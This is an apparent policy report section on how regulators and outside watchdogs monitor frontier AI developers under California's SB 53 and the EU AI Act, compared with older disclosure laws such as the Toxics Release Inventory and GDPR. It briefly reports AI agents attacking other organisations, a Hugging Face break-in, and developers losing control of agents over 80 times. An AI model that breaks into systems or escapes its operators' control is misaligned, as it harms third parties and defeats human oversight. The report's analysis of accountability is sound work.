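However strong a letter is, the AI Office needs staff to read it. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Others work on subjects such as promoting innovation. Agence Europe gave similar figures in June in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

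The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would grow from 72 people to 110. Christoph reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The AI Office's workload is also growing because the Digital Omnibus gave it sole responsibility for more AI systems.

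Limited staff may help explain the AI Office's preference for dialogue, since a meeting with a cooperative developer takes much less work than an evaluation that has to survive a legal challenge. Limited staff also makes outside evidence more valuable, at least if a busy official can check it quickly. A two-page comparison of a developer's promise with its system card is more likely to get attention than a general warning about the company's culture.

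Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

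The Commission has partly done this. It sent formal requests within a month, which is quick for a regulator. But it put its toughest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents had attacked other organisations, and it spent some of its effort on the copyright policies of more than 30 companies. In November, another group of organisations, including Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties still rely on what developers say about themselves.

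The United States, by contrast, has opposed EU fines on American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the EU's competition law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so a large fine for either could cause a similar dispute. There is no public evidence that this pressure has delayed a case, but it gives the Commission another reason to settle cases quietly through commitments. Trump's position has weakened since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the Commission has renewed its push for global AI rules.

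### How the Digital Services Act compares

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Its rules for those companies began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceeding against X that December. It then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they showed platforms the Commission was serious.

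The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million about two years after opening the case. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, it will have started almost as quickly as it did against X. At the same pace, a fine would come around the end of 2028, by which time the developers will probably have replaced the models involved many times. The lack of fines so far is therefore weak evidence of how tough the AI Office will be. The absence of any published evaluation is more worrying, because the AI Office can carry one out without opening a formal proceeding.

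The comparison slightly favors the AI Office. X's duties and the Commission's power to enforce them began at the same time, whereas AI developers had a full year to prepare and the AI Office had a year of dialogue with them. But the DSA team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases.

The DSA also gives outsiders much broader rights to complain and to get data. Users of a platform, and organisations acting for them, can complain to a national regulator about any violation of the law. Approved researchers can demand data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Part of the Commission's fine against X was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to a developer's data, and a developer can refuse to answer a watchdog group's questions without breaking the law.

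## What outside monitoring achieved under earlier disclosure laws

The frontier AI laws are too new to show whether outside monitoring makes developers safer in the long run, but outsiders have done much of the checking under some older disclosure laws for decades. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since the late 1980s, and large companies in Britain have had to report on slavery in their supply chains since 2015. The American law led to large cuts in pollution, while the British law produced thousands of web pages that were nearly useless.

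### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to check the agency, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was sensibly relying on fire alarms, while critics thought it was neglecting its job by patrolling so little. Legal and political scholars have largely adopted the distinction, according to the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*.

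The same choice arises when a state supervises companies. Patrols take staff time even when they find nothing, and they miss whatever falls outside the sample. An inspector who visits 5% of factories each year, chosen at random, will miss 95% of the violations that last only that year, even if she makes no mistakes. Fire alarms shift most of this work to outsiders and direct officials to problems that somebody cares about. But they work only if someone notices the problem, recognises it as a violation and has somewhere to report it. Well-funded groups will raise more alarms than poor ones, and officials have to work out which alarms to believe.

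SB 53 relies almost entirely on complaints to reveal violations because it created no inspectors. The EU's AI Office can look for violations itself by evaluating models, although it hasn't publicly done so yet. Complaints work better for harms that can be repaired afterwards, such as a polluted river, than for catastrophic risks, where a complaint is useful only if it comes before the catastrophe.

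### Slavery statements in Britain

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing about slavery in their operations and supply chains. The requirement covers around 22,000 organisations, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), an impact assessment for a bill that would tighten the rules. The government hoped that consumers, investors and campaigners would read the statements and press companies to do more.

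The UK government itself did very little to enforce the Modern Slavery Act's requirement that companies publish annual statements. The only sanction is a High Court injunction, and Linklaters' *UK Government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties*, a law firm's briefing, mentions no case of a minister seeking one. At first there was no official list of statements, so the nonprofit Business & Human Rights Resource Centre set up its own registry in 2016.

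The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act* (2021) draws on more than 16,000 statements from the first five years. About 40% of the companies that should have published a statement weren't complying. The share that met all three formal requirements (board approval, a director's signature and a link on the company's homepage) rose from 19% in 2018 to 30% in 2020. If that 30% is a share of the companies that published a statement, about 18% of all the companies covered (0.6 × 0.3) met all three.

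The content of the statements was also poor. The Centre scored the 100 largest companies on the London stock exchange against 54 indicators, and the average was 31 out of 100. Marks & Spencer scored 78, so a much better statement was possible. About 75% of the companies said they had a complaints procedure, but none reported receiving a complaint about modern slavery through it. It is hard to believe that none of their supply chains gave cause for one.

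The Centre campaigns for tougher laws, and a weak statement doesn't prove that a company is doing nothing. But a parliamentary committee also found in 2025 that the statements were "not effectively motivating companies" (Gibson Dunn, *UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Publishes Report on Forced Labour*). A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

American import law, by contrast, lets customs block goods it suspects were made with forced labour, and anyone, including campaigners, can send customs evidence. The Centre reports that such bans quickly led suppliers to repay workers millions of dollars in recruitment fees.

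Britain may soon have penalties too. As introduced, the Immigration and Asylum Bill allowed fines of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. It would also make companies cover six topics in their statements and file them in a central registry. The bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). BIICL, a legal research institute, predicts in *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* that more companies will publish statements, but doubts that the statements will be much better. SB 53 has a similar problem, since a developer can cover all ten required topics without promising much on any of them.

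### Conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, covers tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, where armed groups make money from these minerals. American-listed companies that need the minerals for their products must make a reasonable inquiry into where they came from and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every year. If a company has reason to think its minerals came from the region, it must investigate the supply chain further. The law requires companies to report buying minerals that supported the conflict but, as Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, doesn't punish them for it.

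In 2015 the campaign groups Global Witness and Amnesty International examined 100 of the first reports and concluded that 79 didn't meet the law's minimum requirements. The Enough Project, an American group, ranked electronics and jewellery companies on their sourcing. Some companies changed what they bought, and Intel announced in 2014 that its microprocessors were conflict-free.

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, analysed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 conflict minerals filings by companies from 2023. Of the companies that investigated their supply chains further, an estimated 62% couldn't determine where their minerals came from. Because companies often don't know this themselves, readers of the filings often can't tell which companies are funding militias.

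GAO also tested whether the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found no reduction. It compared the territories that the rule was most likely to affect with others nearby between 2004 and 2022, allowing for factors such as mineral prices and rainfall. Violence spread around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to smuggle than the other minerals. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 43–95% higher than before the law. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and the conflict has many other causes, but several academic studies had similar findings. One, by the economist Jeffrey Bloem, found that employment at the tin, tungsten and tantalum mines in his data fell by 42–51%, which may have led some miners to join armed groups.

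The law therefore changed practices as well as paperwork, but partly for the worse. Something similar could happen with AI if developers responded to disclosure duties by moving risky work where it doesn't have to be reported. Under SB 53, for example, a developer could keep a powerful model in-house and never publish a transparency report for it.

The campaign groups also lost much of their leverage over companies that filed poor reports. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. That removed the simplest way to compare companies. SEC staff then decided that a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to call its products conflict-free. In 2017 they said they wouldn't recommend enforcement against companies that left out the description of their supply-chain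 investigation. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports no notable regulatory changes since.

The whole rule is now under threat. Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump in June asking him to end, waive or revise it. They cited GAO's findings and an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. A repeal bill had already cleared committee in March. The case for repeal would be much weaker if the rule's supporters could name a militia that had lost its income because of it. Supporters of the AI laws may face the same demand for results as Congress debates whether to override the states.

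### The Toxics Release Inventory

The most encouraging precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US database of the toxic chemicals that factories release. Congress required factories to report these releases in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A factory that handles enough of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it went into the air, water and ground each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The reporting law itself doesn't limit how much a factory may release.

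The first figures from the US Toxics Release Inventory came out in June 1989. The economist James Hamilton studied 436 listed companies whose factories appeared in them and found that they lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of release. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell the most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. The National Wildlife Federation used the data to publish a ranking called the Toxic 500. In 1988, before the figures were published, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992.

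Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the Toxics Release Inventory's list fell by nearly half. The Inventory didn't cause all of this decline, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the decline wasn't real. Factories mostly estimate their own releases, and Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton later found that air monitors didn't always confirm the large reductions that companies reported. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories that dropped below the reporting threshold and stopped reporting. The Inventory's effect was therefore smaller than the reported figures suggest, but there is still good evidence that publicity reduced pollution.

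The figures were easy to use. A local newspaper could report that a nearby factory had released 200,000 pounds of a solvent, more than any other in the state, and check the next year whether the number had fallen. Investors could treat a high number as a warning of future lawsuits and clean-up costs. The government could fine factories that didn't report, and citizens could sue them. But in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* that an environmental group couldn't sue a company that had filed its overdue reports before the case began. This weakened the right to sue, but the threat of a suit could still get the data published, since a company could avoid the suit by filing first.

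### noyb and the right to a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mainly a privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and shows what a watchdog can do with an enforceable right to complain. Anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to a national regulator or ask a nonprofit to do it for them. If the regulator doesn't handle the complaint, or provides no update within three months, they can take the regulator to court. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

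The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems set up a group called noyb to use these rights. On the day the law took effect, noyb accused Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to agree to the use of their data. France fined Google €50 million the following January, after complaints from noyb and a French group, La Quadrature du Net.

The complaints about Facebook and Instagram went to the Irish regulator because Meta, which owns both, has its European headquarters in Ireland. The regulator's draft decision accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised ads. Regulators from other countries objected, and a board of European regulators overruled the Irish one. The Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

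Meta first responded by changing its legal justification. In November 2023 it began letting Europeans refuse personalised ads, but only if they paid for a version without ads. noyb complained about that too.

noyb got faster results from cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. In May 2021 it used software to find unlawful banners and sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, offering them a month to fix the problems. By noyb's count, the companies fixed 42% of the violations in that time, though 82% of them still hadn't fully complied. It then filed 422 formal complaints. The threat of a complaint was enough to get many violations fixed, even though fines are rare. noyb calculated from official statistics that regulators had imposed a fine in only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

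noyb also had an advantage that AI watchdogs usually lack. A cookie banner with no "reject" button is itself the evidence, and anyone can take a screenshot. An AI developer's skipped safety test leaves nothing to photograph.

### Who detects corporate fraud

Hidden misconduct is a better comparison for a skipped test, and there is good research on who uncovers it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they read around 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the Enron scandal, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media usually call the whistleblower.

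| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The table leaves out short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. They are hard to identify because they have no reason to reveal themselves. The media's share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by the size of fines and settlements, because journalists mostly pursue the biggest cases. The SEC, whose job is to police securities fraud, found fewer cases than employees or journalists did.

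The study can't show how many frauds nobody noticed, and nearly all the cases ended in settlements without an admission of guilt. Even so, the findings give California little reason to expect the attorney general to find most violations of SB 53 without help.

Dyck and colleagues' findings also raise doubts about SB 53's approach to whistleblowers. In 82% of cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees more protection from retaliation, but the study found no evidence that this had any effect.

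Paying whistleblowers seems to work better. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what it recovers, and successful whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 protects covered employees but doesn't reward them, and the AI Office's whistleblower tool offers no reward either. A reward for AI whistleblowers would need a different design, because a skipped safety test doesn't necessarily cost the government money it could recover and share.

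After a 2002 standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of fraud cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. That is a hopeful sign for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, especially if the auditors look for false statements as well as missing documents. But auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client, and Illinois will let developers choose their own auditors.

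### How the AI laws compare

Four laws and a study of fraud can't prove what makes outside monitoring work, but the differences between them are suggestive.

| Law | Can outsiders compare companies? | Who could act on the information? | Can outsiders formally complain or sue? | How has the regulator responded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Modern Slavery Act | Poorly, because companies choose the content | Investors and customers | No | No known injunctions |
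| Section 1502 | Poorly, because many companies can't trace their minerals | Investors and customers | No special right | Staff stopped pursuing some omissions |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, in pounds of each chemical | Neighbours, investors and local press | Yes, over missing reports | Can fine companies that don't report |
| GDPR | Often, if the violation is visible online | Users, regulators and courts | Yes, and they can challenge inaction in court | Some very large fines, but often slow |
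| SB 53 | Partly, but each developer writes its own framework | Mainly the attorney general | No right to a decision | Sued OpenAI under older laws; no public SB 53 case |
| EU AI Act | Poorly, because developers publish little | Mainly the AI Office | Only firms and people who build on a model | Formal requests for information; no fines |

Safety frameworks resemble slavery statements more than emissions data. One developer may describe its cybersecurity risk as "critical" while another uses a numbered tier based on different tests. Scorecards can put the documents on a common scale, but they mostly measure what developers promise. SB 53 is still much stronger than section 54, because a developer has to follow its framework and can be fined if it doesn't. A watchdog can also read every framework closely because there are few large frontier developers, which would have been impractical with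 16,000 slavery statements.

It is less clear who would put pressure on a developer with a bad safety record. People who live next to a chemical plant have an obvious reason to care about its emissions. A catastrophic AI failure could hurt almost anyone, so no group has as strong a reason to organise. Business customers might avoid a model that deletes their files, but they have less reason to leave a developer for skipping a bioweapons test, since most of the harm would fall on others. Investors may pay more attention now that a safety failure has led to lawsuits against OpenAI.

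AI watchdogs therefore depend more on regulators than environmental groups did, and they have fewer rights than noyb. With the GDPR's three-month rule, SB 53 would have let the Midas Project go to court this month if the attorney general still hadn't responded to its September allegations about OpenAI's missing risk tiers. A court order to respond wouldn't guarantee a fine, but it might reveal whether the state thought the allegations were wrong.

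The regulators have made a better start than their predecessors, but in both California and the EU, the strongest known action followed an attack that was already public. Neither regulator has shown that it will act on a missing assessment before anything goes wrong.

Even with better rights and faster regulators, it would be hard to tell whether the AI laws were working. A factory releases chemicals every year, so a fall from 200,000 pounds to 100,000 is visible, but catastrophes are too rare to track this way. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10), and the second about a 99% chance (0.999^10). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of which developer was ten times more dangerous.

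Watchdogs could instead track warning signs that happen more often, such as how many times a developer loses control of its agents per million runs. OpenAI has reportedly admitted over 80 such losses to California, so there are incidents to count. But developers would have to agree on what counts as a loss of control and publish the number of runs. They could also lower their reported rate by looking less carefully for incidents, so someone independent would have to check the logs, as air monitors checked factories' emissions.

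## Whether naming individual developers is still needed once a law is in force

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Watchdogs can expect the same objection. The Midas Project, for example, has made both of its public SB 53 allegations against OpenAI. If all large frontier developers now have the same duties, and a public official can enforce them, it is fair to ask why private groups should keep naming individual companies.

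### The case for leaving it to the authorities

Before SB 53, naming a company was one of the few ways to put pressure on it. No official could make a developer publish a safety framework, so critics tried to embarrass the developers that hadn't. The law applies pressure more evenly, because it requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, whether or not journalists have written about it.

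An attorney general is also easier to hold to account than a watchdog. He has to set out his allegations in court, where the developer can answer them, and voters can remove him. A watchdog chooses its own targets and standards. Attorney General Rob Bonta is also looking at more than one company. He said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office says it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law too (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

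The authorities can also demand evidence that critics can't get. OpenAI told Bonta's office, not a watchdog, that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times. A watchdog that relies on a system card may accuse a developer of skipping an assessment that the developer completed but didn't publish.

Finally, public criticism can fall hardest on the developers that disclose the most. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash over safety incidents could lead developers to obscure important information and assessors to soften critical conclusions, though they present this as a possibility rather than a finding. If two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one publishes eight while the other publishes one, a journalist who counts published incidents will conclude that the more open developer is eight times worse. That gives developers a reason to publish less. Confidential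 reports to Cal OES avoid this problem because a developer can be frank with the state without exposing itself to public criticism.

### Why enforcement still depends on named cases

The main weakness of the case against naming developers is that it assumes the authorities will find violations. Under California's SB 53, they rely on press reports, tips and their own suspicions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a stricter federal law, warned in November 2025 that the state might therefore enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases".

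Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion. It rates SB 53 on ten principles and gives it no rating higher than "partial". It rates accountability and governance only "vague", because the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. The overall result is a bit harsh, since some of the principles, such as the handling of training data, have little to do with SB 53's purpose. But the two "vague" ratings are relevant here, because an independent audit and a dedicated regulator would make outside monitoring less necessary.

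The first year fits the prediction so far. Bonta's suit followed an attack that was already world news, while the Midas Project's less publicized allegations haven't led to any public case.

Even when all developers have the same legal duties, monitors still need to name individual ones, because each developer writes its own framework and is liable for its own violations. An attorney general can't act on a complaint that "AI companies are skipping their risk assessments." The attorney general needs to know which company promised the assessment, in which version of its framework, and which model it released without one.

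Officials rely on public information about named companies. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of state attorneys general asked it to preserve all potentially relevant records. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record". Such requests need to be made quickly because companies can destroy evidence unintentionally. OpenAI had already wiped its agents' first message board by rebuilding the system it was on. The attorneys general could ask for the remaining records only because they knew which company to write to.

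Without outsiders, the public might rarely learn which developers were involved in incidents. Cal OES will anonymise its yearly summary. Bonta announced his investigation of the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI had disclosed its role. In February his office wouldn't say whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegations. Unless he sues or the developer discloses its role, nobody in the state government has to tell the public which company was responsible.

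Lawmakers can also learn from named cases what a law fails to cover. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers this gap in the law a mistake. An anonymous statistic about "one cybersecurity incident" would have been much less persuasive, and OpenAI would probably have felt less need to ask for a stronger law.

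Naming individual developers can also benefit the careful ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims and spend less. If customers can't tell them apart, the extra spending is a competitive disadvantage. A serious failure at one company can also damage the whole industry's reputation.

The backlash problem remains, but I don't think it justifies silence. SB 53's confidential channel covers only a few kinds of incident, and much of the most useful information, such as Anthropic's long risk reports, goes beyond what the law requires. Developers could stop publishing this information if every disclosure brought them bad press. Watchdogs can reduce this risk by criticising secrecy at least as hard as the incidents. In the example above, the headline should be that one developer published eight incidents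 and the other's record is unknown.

Pusateri's objection that other companies have the same problem is a weak defence, as it would be for a speeding driver. It would be stronger if Bonta ignored similar conduct elsewhere. Anthropic has found four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, so a watchdog that reported OpenAI's incidents should examine those just as closely, even though they may turn out to be much less serious.

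### How much detection adds to the expected fine

A simple formula, in the spirit of the economist Gary Becker's work on crime, shows what outsiders can add to deterrence:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of enforcement × fine

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue that skips a promised safety test would face a maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53 and 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, under the EU AI Act. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone detects the violation and a 50% chance of enforcement, meaning that an authority then imposes that maximum. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000 in California and 0.1 × 0.5 × $1.5 billion = $75 million in the EU.

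The table keeps the chance of enforcement at 50% and varies the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty under SB 53 | Expected penalty under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $7.5 million |
| 10% | $50,000 | $75 million |
| 50% | $250,000 | $375 million |
| 100% | $500,000 | $750 million |

Whether these penalties deter the developer depends on what it gains by skipping the test. The developer earns about $960 million a week. If skipping the test lets it release a model one week earlier, and the earlier release raises that week's revenue by 1%, it gains around $9.6 million.

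California's maximum fine under SB 53 is smaller than the gain from skipping the test, so it wouldn't make the test worthwhile even if detection and enforcement were certain. In the EU, the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the chance of detection passes about 1.3%. If outsiders raised the chance of detection from 1% to 10%, they would add $67.5 million to the expected penalty in the EU and only $45,000 in California. But the EU requires developers to publish the least, so outsiders have less information there, even though their monitoring would add the most to the expected penalty.

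The chance of enforcement matters just as much, because the formula multiplies the two. Privacy regulators imposed a fine in only 1.3% of GDPR cases. If the AI Office fined as rarely, the expected EU penalty at 10% detection would fall from $75 million to about $2 million, and skipping the test would be profitable again.

These numbers are only illustrative. They are based on a single violation by a developer that thinks only about money, and on the maximum fine, which would be unusual for a first offence. They leave out other consequences, such as a court order to change the developer's practices.

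### When bad publicity costs more than the fine

The formula also leaves out the cost of bad publicity. Adding it gives:

expected cost = chance of detection × (chance of enforcement × fine + cost of bad publicity)

With a 50% chance of enforcement, bad publicity matters more than SB 53's fine once it costs the hypothetical developer over $500,000, or about five minutes' revenue. In the EU, it would have to cost over $750 million, or 1.5% of a year's revenue, to outweigh the fine. So almost any noticeable loss of business outweighs the fine in California, but only a serious scandal would cost the developer enough to do so in Europe.

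Bad publicity can cost a developer more than a small fine and still not deter the violation. With a 10% chance of detection in California, it would have to cost about $96 million to cancel out the $9.6 million gain. That is roughly 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue, which is plausible if a few large customers leave but not if coverage ends after a day.

How much a penalty damages a company's reputation depends heavily on who the misconduct hurt. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), the economists John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied companies that British financial authorities had penalised. The damage to the companies' reputations, measured by their share prices, averaged almost nine times the fines, but it occurred only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, not third parties.

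Publicity may be a weak deterrent for catastrophic risk, because most of the victims would be third parties rather than the developer's customers. A developer whose agents delete its customers' files may lose business quickly, while one that skips a test for bioweapons risk may lose almost none. Publicity will probably hurt a developer more if it leads to lawsuits, if scarce researchers leave, or if customers can see that a competitor did better. For customers to see that, someone has to compare developers by name.

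Innocent developers are also more likely to suffer bad publicity than a fine, which is unfair to them and weakens deterrence. Suppose a watchdog accuses 10% of the developers that skip a test, but also wrongly accuses 5% of those that run it. If each accusation costs a developer $100 million, skipping the test raises its expected cost from $5 million to $10 million, and only that $5 million difference deters it. If the watchdog accused both groups equally often, it would do a lot of damage without deterring anyone from skipping the test.

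### Naming as evidence and naming as campaigning

Watchdogs name developers for two different reasons. One is to present evidence, by making a specific claim that others can check, such as "OpenAI's framework promised a loss-of-control assessment, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't contain one." The other is to campaign, by using the company to win support for a broader demand, such as a pause on building more powerful models. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer could disprove the statement by producing a document. OpenAI could do that for the missing assessment, but not for a claim that it is reckless.

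The new laws make the first kind of naming more valuable, because there is now an authority to send the evidence to. They reduce the need for the second kind, at least in California, where campaigners no longer have to shame large frontier developers into having a framework. But campaigns still matter for conduct that is legal. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from writing a framework that says, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. An attorney general might be unable to act against such a framework, but critics could make it very embarrassing for the developer.

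The same group can campaign for new rules and allege violations of existing ones, as long as readers can tell the two apart. If a press release demands a ban on superintelligence in one paragraph and alleges a violation of SB 53 in the next, a sceptical official may dismiss the allegation as part of the campaign.

### What fair monitoring requires

The most important rule is to apply the same test to every developer the law covers. If the Midas Project checks OpenAI's system cards for missing risk assessments, it should do the same for every other developer, looking for the assessments each one promised for new models in its own framework. It should also publish the checks that developers passed.

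A watchdog that only counts violations can make the developers that promise the most look the worst. A developer that makes 40 checkable promises and breaks two has a failure rate of 5%. One that makes five and breaks one has a failure rate of 20%, but would look better because it broke fewer promises. The failure rate is imperfect too, since a single skipped bioweapons test can matter more than ten late documents.

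Small groups may not have time to check every developer. They can still be fair by saying which ones they checked and why, so that readers don't assume Google has a clean record just because a report doesn't mention it.

A watchdog should also give the developer a chance to reply before it publishes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors similarly let companies correct factual errors, add missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions, without giving them control over the result. The final record should include the companies' objections where appropriate. A watchdog could allow a week for a reply, or less if people are in immediate danger. It should save copies of the relevant web pages before contacting the developer, in case the developer changes them.

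Developers' replies are especially useful because most promises are probably kept. Suppose a watchdog checks 210 promises, ten of which have been broken. It catches eight of the broken promises but also wrongly flags ten (5%) of the 200 kept ones. Ten of its 18 accusations are then false, even though it judged most promises correctly. If the developers' replies clear up eight of those ten mistakes, eight of the remaining ten accusations will be right, making the list much more useful to an attorney general's office.

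Some mistakes will still get through, so corrections have to be quick and easy to see. Fortune did this well with its article on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegations. On the day of publication, it moved OpenAI's denial higher up, changed the headline to show that OpenAI disputed the claim, and clarified a point about OpenAI's safety report. The article lists all three changes at the end. But a correction doesn't completely undo a first impression, and the article's web address still contains the words "openai violated californias ai safety law".

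Finally, a watchdog has to separate illegal conduct from weak policy. It could do this with a few fixed labels:

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent violation | A legal duty applies and the public evidence suggests that the developer broke it | OpenAI's missing loss-of-control assessments, with its denial alongside |
| Unclear | The wording or some missing fact could clear the developer | The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy |
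| Broken voluntary promise | The promise isn't part of a legally binding framework | A company that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and missed the deadline |
| Weak but legal policy | The developer follows the law but does less than it should | A developer that drops a pledge to pause, then publishes and justifies the change |

A civil society group can allege that a developer has violated the law, but only a court can establish the violation. The group can argue as forcefully as it likes about what developers ought to do, because that is a matter of opinion.

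### Who pays the watchdogs

Watchdogs' funding can come from people with an interest in their findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI generally depend on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. They cite a rule of thumb from financial auditing that a client providing more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees can threaten its independence. Many small nonprofits would exceed that threshold. For example, a group with a budget of $1 million that receives $300,000 from one donor gets 30% of its income from that donor.

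Philanthropic money isn't necessarily neutral. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Anthropic has the best grade in the institute's index. Readers should know about this connection, but it doesn't show that the grade is wrong. Outside experts do the grading, and Anthropic also came first in SaferAI's study.

The OpenAI Foundation could create a bigger conflict of interest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that nonprofit leaders worry about the foundation's close ties to the company, which has almost the same board. A watchdog that took a large grant from the foundation would find it harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, and harder to persuade people when it cleared OpenAI. A group funded by one of OpenAI's competitors would have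 the opposite problem.

Watchdogs should at least disclose their major donors, any shares their staff hold in developers, and any recent jobs their staff held at those companies. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic shouldn't have the final say on an allegation against Anthropic or its competitor OpenAI. More funders would also help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits, but acknowledge there is little evidence on how well these options work.

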